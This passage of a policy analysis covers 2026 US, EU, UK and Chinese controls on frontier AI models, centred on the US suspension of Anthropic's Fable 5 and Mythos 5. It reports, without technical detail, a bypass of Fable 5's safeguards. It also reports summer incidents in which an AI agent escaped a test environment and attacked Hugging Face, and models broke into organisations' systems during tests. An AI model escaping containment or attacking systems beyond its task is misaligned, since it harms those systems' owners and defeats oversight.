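The legal dispute depends on what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses its models. The weights are the easiest part to treat as an export because they are the technology itself, but they stay on the servers when a customer asks a question. A control on weights alone would therefore mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

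The letter went further and treated access to the running model as something BIS could control. BIS's past guidance suggests otherwise. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it, because such access reveals nothing. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or code. The House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

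The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access begins to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. It is hard to see why laborious extraction should count for a model but not for ordinary software.

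Individual answers might be a firmer basis for control than whole models. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyber attacks. A working exploit sent to a customer abroad could plausibly meet that definition. Because the letter named whole models rather than kinds of answer, it would have required a licence both for that exploit and for a translated router manual, which could not meet the definition.

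The government therefore had fairly good authority over weights and an arguable case for some outputs, but its claim to control all foreign use was much weaker. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the letter struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide the question. Mayer Brown suggests that next time BIS publish a temporary control listing the technical features that concern it. Other developers would then know whether their models were affected, which they could not learn from a private letter to a competitor.

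### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

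Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, describes the order as a directive "to suspend all access" by foreign nationals. However, the letter required the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. Lutnick's next letter also referred to licences. The documents therefore support reading the order as a licence requirement. Its immediate effect was suspension, because Anthropic had no licence and faced criminal and civil penalties if it continued. The difference matters to foreign users in principle, since BIS could have licensed a particular hospital or bank, but in practice the company and the department negotiated for two and a half weeks.

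| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Shut off worldwide | Shut off worldwide |
| 26 June | Still off | Licence requirement waived for listed organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back online worldwide | Back for approved US organisations; talks continue on other partners |

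The letter of 26 June dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in its Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

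This made nationality matter in an odd way. A French engineer could use Mythos 5 if she worked for a listed American utility, but not if she worked for a utility in France.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to DW, which relied on a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, among other conditions. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and quick reports of serious misuse. It also retrained one of its filters, which it says now blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The new filter interrupts legitimate coding work more often, a drawback of the settlement for users everywhere.

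Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back for the American organisations approved on 26 June, but Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other domestic and international Glasswing partners. Although the formal controls had ended, their access now depended on private talks between Anthropic and the government rather than on a legal document.

### What prompted the order

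According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Both the government and Anthropic accept that the safeguards could be bypassed, but they disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official on the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

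According to Anthropic's technical account, Fable 5 identified several flaws in the Amazon report and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers very little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, although this is Anthropic's report of CAISI's view.

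The government's account contains no claims that another laboratory could test. The letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no details. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation, then said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, not BIS. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing the finding down, but its account does include testable claims.

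It is also unclear whether officials had approved the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and cleared it for release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats an official's claim that the administration had tried and failed to get the release paused. Both accounts could be true if that attempt came after the launch.

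Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad before the June letter. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. When the letter became known, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. These facts make it reasonable to suspect that the quarrel affected the severity of the response, but they do not prove that the security concern was a pretext.

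Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the June finding would have scored low on added capability. The score would not bind the government, but officials would have to explain why they disagreed with it.

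### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to take a gentler approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. It calls them "covered frontier models" and leaves the definition to a classified test of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

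A developer finishing a new model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. During this process, the developer and the government choose the partners together, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening critical infrastructure. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before its public release.

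The length of the government's preview was negotiated. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed text with a May draft that allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted. This small change looks more significant after June.

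The order states that nothing in its section on model release authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. That statement covers only the one section, and a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal authority. Commerce could therefore require licences under export law without contradicting the order's wording.

In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer skipped the order's process, and that companies were now aware of this. A company can still decline the review, but it now risks an overnight licence requirement.

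Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, a second developer held back a release. Mayer Brown describes a company, which it does not name, that announced on 26 June that it had shown its new models to the government. Officials had asked the company to release them first to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Axios reported at about the same time that one of OpenAI's models had gone through government reviews that OpenAI called unsustainable. The pressure had evidently spread beyond Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the whole policy was a personal feud.

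### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to set the threshold and design the framework. More than two months later, the administration had still not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, published on 13 October, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and lists what remained unclear, including which models it covers, who has seen the framework and whether it stops developers sharing models with foreign governments.

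There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, because a published test could show attackers which abilities worry the NSA most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already hold security clearances, so they could check a classified test without making it public, and they do not depend on developers for money.

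The same argument does not justify secret criteria for trusted partners, because telling a water company what security controls it needs would reveal nothing about a model's weaknesses. Yet there are no public criteria, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as among the most sought-after in corporate America. A company left off the list cannot tell whether the reason is its security controls, its lack of political connections or its location outside the United States. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US standards agency, NIST, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This would help a small American utility, but it would help a foreign one only if NIST also made clear that foreign organisations could qualify.

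Even with good criteria, a voluntary system could miss important models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identifies possible gaps, including developers who decline to take part, a threshold that is too narrow, and a review too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats would also be an attractive target for spies. The June order reduced the problem of developers declining by making refusal riskier, but it did not address the others.

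### The dispute over Britain's AI Security Institute

The framework raises the question of whether a foreign government's own testers can see an American model before the US government has finished with it.

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked with both the US government and Britain's AISI to test the model's safeguards. But in September, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until the US review was complete. By 11 October, the office had reportedly reversed that position. These are press accounts, so the exact terms of the request and its reversal remain uncertain.

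AISI had still tested GPT-6 Astra, although it may have done some of that work before the request. AISI also received GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch, which is better evidence of the reversal because it shows that developers could again share a model with Britain before release. American agencies could have finished their own review first, so Britain had not necessarily regained equal access.

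The executive order is compatible with either arrangement. It gives the government a preview before "other trusted partners" but does not mention allied governments, so it is unclear whether their testing bodies count as trusted partners. Two days after the reported reversal, Conner still considered foreign sharing an open question. A cautious developer would have had good reason to ask the US government before sharing a model with a foreign testing body.

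American officials might defend a short delay. Pre-release tests can reveal abilities or weaknesses that a government would rather learn about before anyone else, even a close ally, and every additional tester adds some risk of a leak. But a delay would make the testing worse. AISI has long experience with these models, and if it were kept out until the end, the developer would not have its findings when they were easiest to act on. British agencies would also have less time to issue warnings.

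Such a delay would put the British at a disadvantage, but it would not create a conflict of laws, because no British rule required the developers to hand over the models. The fragmentation would have been more serious if American officials had also refused to share their own results. The two countries' institutes had published joint results on Kimi K3 as recently as July, so the September request looks more like a decision about American models than a general end to cooperation.

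### Did American systems come first?

The administration's official aim was to secure American systems. The order refers to an "America First cybersecurity effort", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure as the order's purpose. A government is responsible for its own hospitals and power stations before anyone else's, and a head start is most useful in the months before attackers have a comparable model. Other countries also get some of the benefit through patches to widely used software.

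Parts of the order fit that aim well. Besides the early preview, it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Company programmes tend to miss these organisations. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear who will pay.

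The June letter set American defenders back instead of putting them first. Operators of American infrastructure lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and American users of Fable 5 lost access for nearly three. The immediate cause was that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. But the letter gave the company no time to build a system for doing so, and the government, which had worked with Anthropic for months, could have found out that the company lacked one.

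Security professionals made a similar complaint within two days, in an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, counted 54 signatories. Reuters soon reported more than 80, and The Record later reported more than 100. The signatories included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and the chief executive of the security firm Sophos. They argued that other models could find the same kinds of flaws, so taking the best tools from defenders created danger "without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing quickly.

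The two parts of that argument are slightly at odds, because a defender who loses Fable 5 has not lost much if GPT-5.5 can do the same work. The argument is stronger when it treats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately. The reported bypass exposed abilities that many models have, but the order also cut off access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic rated above any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The letter is good evidence of professional opinion but rather weak evidence of measured harm, because it gave no count of flaws that went unfixed during the shutdown. The signatories were also potential customers or worked for companies that sell security products.

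Nationality is also a poor guide to whose work protects American systems. An American clinic may use a router made in Taiwan, with code maintained by volunteers in Germany and Brazil. If those volunteers cannot use the best model to search the code for flaws, the clinic stays exposed until someone else finds them. The 26 June exemption covered the foreign employees of listed organisations, but not the foreign suppliers on which those organisations also depend.

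Allied governments were more worried about the precedent than about the days they had lost. French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Évian soon afterwards. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive, and the meeting was inconclusive. The timing of Trump's executive order had made matters worse. He signed it on the same day that Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos for organisations in Europe and elsewhere, so European partners gained access to a restricted model just as Washington set up a process that could put them behind American agencies.

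The legal scholar Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, whether the security concern was sound or the response excessive. The record mostly supports him on intent, since the shutdown also affected Americans and the Commerce Department ended it within three weeks. But a European hospital deciding whether to rely on an American model has to plan for what the US government can do, whatever its motives. The episode showed that a private letter can remove such a model in an evening, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American.

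## The European Union and the United Kingdom: inspection without control of supply

The American government can stop a company from supplying its models abroad, but neither the European Union nor Britain can force a company to provide access. Both can examine some models, the EU under its legal powers and Britain through voluntary agreements with developers.

### The Commission's powers over models

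The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems that companies build with them. The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most of the systems. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

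The Act imposes stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning serious harm that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities and can spread at scale through the products and services that depend on it. A model usually enters this group because its training used more than a set amount of computation. According to its guidance, the European Commission can also designate a model because of its tested capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate. A model that writes exploits for a component found in a dozen brands of router would be an obvious candidate for designation.

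Providers of these models have to assess and reduce the risk that people will use them for cyber attacks. They also have to protect the model itself from theft and tampering. If the Commission doubts that a provider has done so, it has four main powers:

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline |
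| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Article 93 | Ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The provider has not met its duties, or the risk is serious |
| Article 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider must first have a chance to respond |

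For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Article 92 matters most for cyber security because it covers evaluations of the model itself, and a company's documents may not reveal what its model can do. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

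*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and host servers when evaluating it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It can request the same access as the provider's own employees and set minimum speeds so that a slow connection doesn't spoil the test. It can also make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do, since a tester probing how a model might attack a European power grid may not want an American company to keep a record of the questions.

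The regulation also lets the Commission act urgently, before any formal proceedings, to stop a provider from making a model available in the EU if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This is the nearest European equivalent to the letter that shut off Fable 5. However, the Commission has to identify a published duty that the provider appears to have broken, and its order would cover only the European market.

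### Access for outside evaluators

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits companies with the riskiest models to use qualified, independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to send any resulting reports to the AI Office. RUSI pointed out that the Code does not define the "appropriate access" these evaluators should get.

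The Commission has therefore specified the access its own inspectors can demand, but not the access independent evaluators should get. A developer could give an evaluator three days with a filtered version of the model and call that appropriate. An evaluator who disagreed could not point to a minimum number of days or a right to test with the filters off. A flexible standard has some merit, because a test of hacking ability needs different access from a test of political persuasion, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But evaluators depend on developers for future work, which weakens their position in arguing about a vague standard.

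The Commission may have trouble finding experts for its own evaluations as well. It must consider whether a candidate has had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, but the people who know these models best have often worked for the companies that make them.

### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in the last week of August, when it sent requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* carried confirmation from the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, during the week, which makes the earlier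 date more likely.

One set of requests covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that it went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, so much of this first round was about copyright rather than cyber security.

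The requests followed a series of incidents over the summer. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The Commission said it was in close contact with both companies but did not name the recipients of its requests.

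According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. For models, however, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider can also be fined for failing to respond to an Article 91 request.

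As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not ordered a compulsory evaluation or imposed a fine by early December. The AI Office had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It is too early to tell whether it will use its stronger powers, because the need for them depends on how companies answer the first requests.

### A model kept off the European market

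Suppose an American developer builds a model that finds flaws in router software better than any public model does. The developer keeps it on American servers and gives access only to American companies, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. Can the European Commission inspect the model?

The AI Act probably does not let the Commission inspect an unreleased model that its developer has no plans to offer in Europe. The Act's duties fall on a "provider", which the definitions accompanying SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* limit to someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Decoder reported that Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the Act, gave this as the reason the EU had been sidelined over Mythos.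 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, which seems too broad for a model with no planned European release.

Under EU guidelines, even a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. If the developer's European chatbot needed the restricted model to screen every request, the Act could apply. If the developer used the model only to check the chatbot's code for flaws, the case for applying the Act would be weaker, because the chatbot would run without the check.

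If the developer offers the model to a power company in Germany, this would probably count as placing it on the market and trigger the Act's duties for systemic risk. The Act therefore gives developers a small reason to exclude European defenders. The effect is probably modest for a company like Anthropic, which already sells other powerful models in Europe and has signed the Code. It did not stop Anthropic from admitting European organisations to Project Glasswing in June.

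Even with the model on the market, the Commission could not order the developer to supply a hospital in Lisbon. Access under Article 92 must serve the evaluation, so the Commission's experts could test whether the model finds router flaws but could not lend it to the hospital to search for them. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model would take it away from European users. ENISA got access to Mythos through an agreement the EU negotiated with Anthropic, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

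The Code lists staged access among its examples of safety measures, which gives developers some support for holding a model back. A company that admits 50 organisations first and others later can say it is following European guidance, though the Code does not say that any of the 50 should be European.

### The July action plan

The Commission acknowledged much of this problem in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July. It complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who gets the strongest models. The plan has three measures on evaluation and access:

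- **An EU evaluation capacity (2027).** The Commission will fund a body to test models and their safeguards, including for cyber security. Developers could use it as an outside evaluator under the Code.
- **A Blueprint for structured access (due in the last quarter of 2026).** The Commission and ENISA will set out which European organisations should qualify for restricted models and what security they need.
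- **A secure testing platform (due in the same quarter).** ENISA and the Commission's research centre will let public bodies and infrastructure operators try out AI tools on simulated systems.

The evaluation capacity would address a weakness, since the Commission admits that most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU. The Commission will also propose criteria for the evaluators that companies use under the Code. The plan describes these criteria as qualifications and does not mention a minimum level of access, so "appropriate access" may remain as vague as before.

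The Blueprint is the measure that comes closest to addressing supply, but it will not place any new obligations on developers. It could still save them work. An American company may not know which of two Portuguese water utilities has good security, and common European criteria would give it some basis for choosing between them. The Blueprint should also ask developers for early notice of their access programmes and include a plan in case a company or a foreign government cuts off access. That plan appears to be a response to June's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Separately, the Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states, which might get better terms from a developer, but the buyers would still need an American licence if Washington required one.

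The testing platform will mainly help those who already have access. Participants must bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so a utility that Anthropic has turned down cannot try Anthropic's restricted model there. The plan recommends that such organisations use models already available, including open-source ones. It also proposes a pilot in which sponsors would lend staff or AI tools to volunteers who maintain important open-source software. The pilot might help a clinic more than the Blueprint would, because repairing the clinic's router is more urgent than giving it a model.

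Only European models would remove the dependence on American supply. According to the plan, building them would cost hundreds of billions of euros, much of it private money. By the end of the current budget, EU research programmes will have put about €200 million into AI for cyber security. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) argues that Europe has confused the ability to make rules with the ability to build the technology. The plan's figures support the paper's view of the size of the gap, but its prediction of lasting subordination relies on a speculative scenario set in 2031.

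### Britain's voluntary arrangement

Britain's AISI had early access to Mythos Preview but no legal right to it. The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and has £100 million in public funding. It can pay more than normal government rates, which has helped it recruit well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April 2026, it had tested three frontier models before their public launch.

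The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff that spring, but they cover the whole AI Act, and only one unit works on safety. In autumn 2025 the Office was struggling to hire. Several leadership posts were empty, and pay scales were rigid. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

Developers cooperate with AISI partly because its testers are skilled, but also because it is not a regulator. If the testers find a way round a model's safeguards, the developer can fix the problem before launch. The same finding by the AI Office could also be used as evidence for a fine. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

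AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but the developer of a closed model can decide when AISI gets it and for how long. Access also depends on the US government's goodwill. After the White House's request in September, Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that access returned after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Lobbying was his main remedy because Anthropic had not broken any British law.

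### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government is seeking some legal powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not originally about AI. The bill updates 2018 rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* lists stronger duties to report incidents and new powers over critical suppliers among the bill's main changes. The bill had reached the House of Lords by June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

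The government began adding AI to the cyber bill in the autumn. In September, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In October, Narayan prepared to announce amendments that would tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches.

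The UK government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The government also plans to limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which would exclude Japan and South Korea.

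In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a much broader clause. On her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, order them to run tests and punish those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The two accounts are compatible, since investigators might need to test a model to find out how it contributed to an incident. But Smith is arguing against the clause, so her account is better evidence of what critics fear than of how ministers would use the powers.

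Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko separately put forward three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, citing the Hugging Face attack. These are not government amendments, and the government had already rejected another peer's idea of a single cyber regulator.

In late October the bill was at report stage in the Lords, with the AI clause due for debate on 26 October. Smith expected that debate to be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause. Even if the bill became law unchanged, companies would not know the details until the government had consulted industry and written secondary legislation. Neither Telecompaper nor Smith describes a duty to supply British defenders with a model.

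### Law or consent

The European approach offers more legal certainty than the British one. A developer can read who may inspect its model, on what grounds and with what penalties. It has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them. Legal certainty also protects the AI Office, which keeps its powers if a company changes its chief executive or loses interest in cooperating, whereas under the British arrangement the company can stop sharing.

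Britain has been faster, though the comparison is a little unfair because the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers when AISI tested Mythos Preview in April. The Office now has those powers, but a compulsory evaluation still requires a consultation, a formal decision and a deadline for the provider. AISI can begin testing as soon as a developer sends it a model.

Critics add that regulation delays model releases. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The British figure is hard to attribute to the AI Act, which does not apply there. The Act might partly explain the extra four percentage points in the EU, but European privacy and competition law could also explain them.

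The EU publishes its rules but has so far said little about individual models. It has not named the companies it questioned in August, and evaluators must protect the business secrets they see. The UK's AISI has no comparable rulebook, but it has published detailed results for named models, so the public has learned more about models' cyber abilities from the UK's voluntary system than from the EU. Both are more open than the American review, whose threshold is classified.

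The best argument for the European approach is that it also covers developers who would never volunteer. A company that wants to sell a powerful model in Europe cannot refuse inspection on the grounds that it dislikes the inspectors or fears what they will find. The best argument for the British approach is that willing cooperation can improve a model before release, whereas a company under investigation has reason to disclose only what it must. The British bill could combine the two approaches, but if developers came to see AISI as a regulator, they might become as wary of it as they are of the AI Office.

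Both approaches remain subject to US control. The EU would have a firmer legal claim than Britain had in September, but that claim could conflict with US export rules. If the Commission requested a model's weights and the US Commerce Department required a licence to send them abroad, a developer without the licence could not obey both. Its simplest option might be to withdraw the model from Europe.

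## China and the open-weight alternative

European organisations that cannot get a restricted American model can use a Chinese one instead, because most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights. A hospital in Lisbon, for example, can download one without applying for access. Access to future models depends partly on the Chinese government, which spent much of 2026 considering how far to control exports of the country's best models.

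### Rules on services and investors

China's older AI rules mostly concern what companies offer at home. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in China. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes an industry under strict content controls and a licensing regime. These rules do not by themselves stop a developer from publishing weights for foreigners to use. The two-day reporting duty for software flaws covers vendors' products, not models.

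The Chinese state also influences who owns AI developers. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents and had moved to Singapore. On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East calls this use of China's foreign-investment review unprecedented. Moving its headquarters evidently did not take Manus out of Chinese jurisdiction.

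An opinion column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3, needs official approval before it takes foreign venture capital. The column also describes legal scholars trying to draft a law that might let the government confine frontier models to China or withhold them from the public. The reported approval requirement covers only one company, and the scholars' proposal is even further from being a general rule.

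### The export proposal of October 2026

According to the same column, the Commerce Ministry met large technology companies in mid-2026 to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. The announcement also contains a rule that took effect the same day, though news reports focused on the draft additions.

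ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the rule in force requires companies to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, as well as exports already under way. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Registration lets the ministry see what companies are exporting, but it would need a licence requirement to refuse an export.

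The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any one of three tests. The first is training with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the American Diffusion rule. China's Commerce Ministry condemned that rule in January 2025 as a misuse of export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). No Chinese model had reached the threshold by October 2026, and the largest had used about a fifth as many operations. The second test, at least 2 trillion parameters, already covers Kimi K3 and three other models. The third is a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations of criteria such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. Ranking bodies disagree, so this test could cover a wide range of models.

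KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* adds that the draft would ban all exports of models trained on sensitive national data. The ministries published the draft while Beijing and Washington were negotiating a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect existing copies of Kimi K3. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that it would also leave out many services that foreigners use through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American letter in June took almost the opposite approach, treating a foreigner's use of a model on an American server as an export. The Chinese draft would let the Lisbon hospital keep using many hosted services, which Beijing could cut off later, but would restrict new downloadable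 models, which Beijing could not take back once the hospital had copies.

New open-weight releases are the main uncertainty. Deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, but the ministry promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. If licences are automatic, Chinese developers can keep publishing much as before, but the ministry will have a procedure it could tighten at any time.

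The ministry says it wants to stop malicious groups from using the technology against critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The exemption for remote use fits ChinaTalk's view better, since attackers can also work through an online service, although the provider can monitor it for abuse.

The comment period closed on 15 November. Unless the ministries have since adopted a final catalogue, the licences and bans remain proposals and the registration duty still applies.

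| Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Content controls and licensing for AI services in China | In force |
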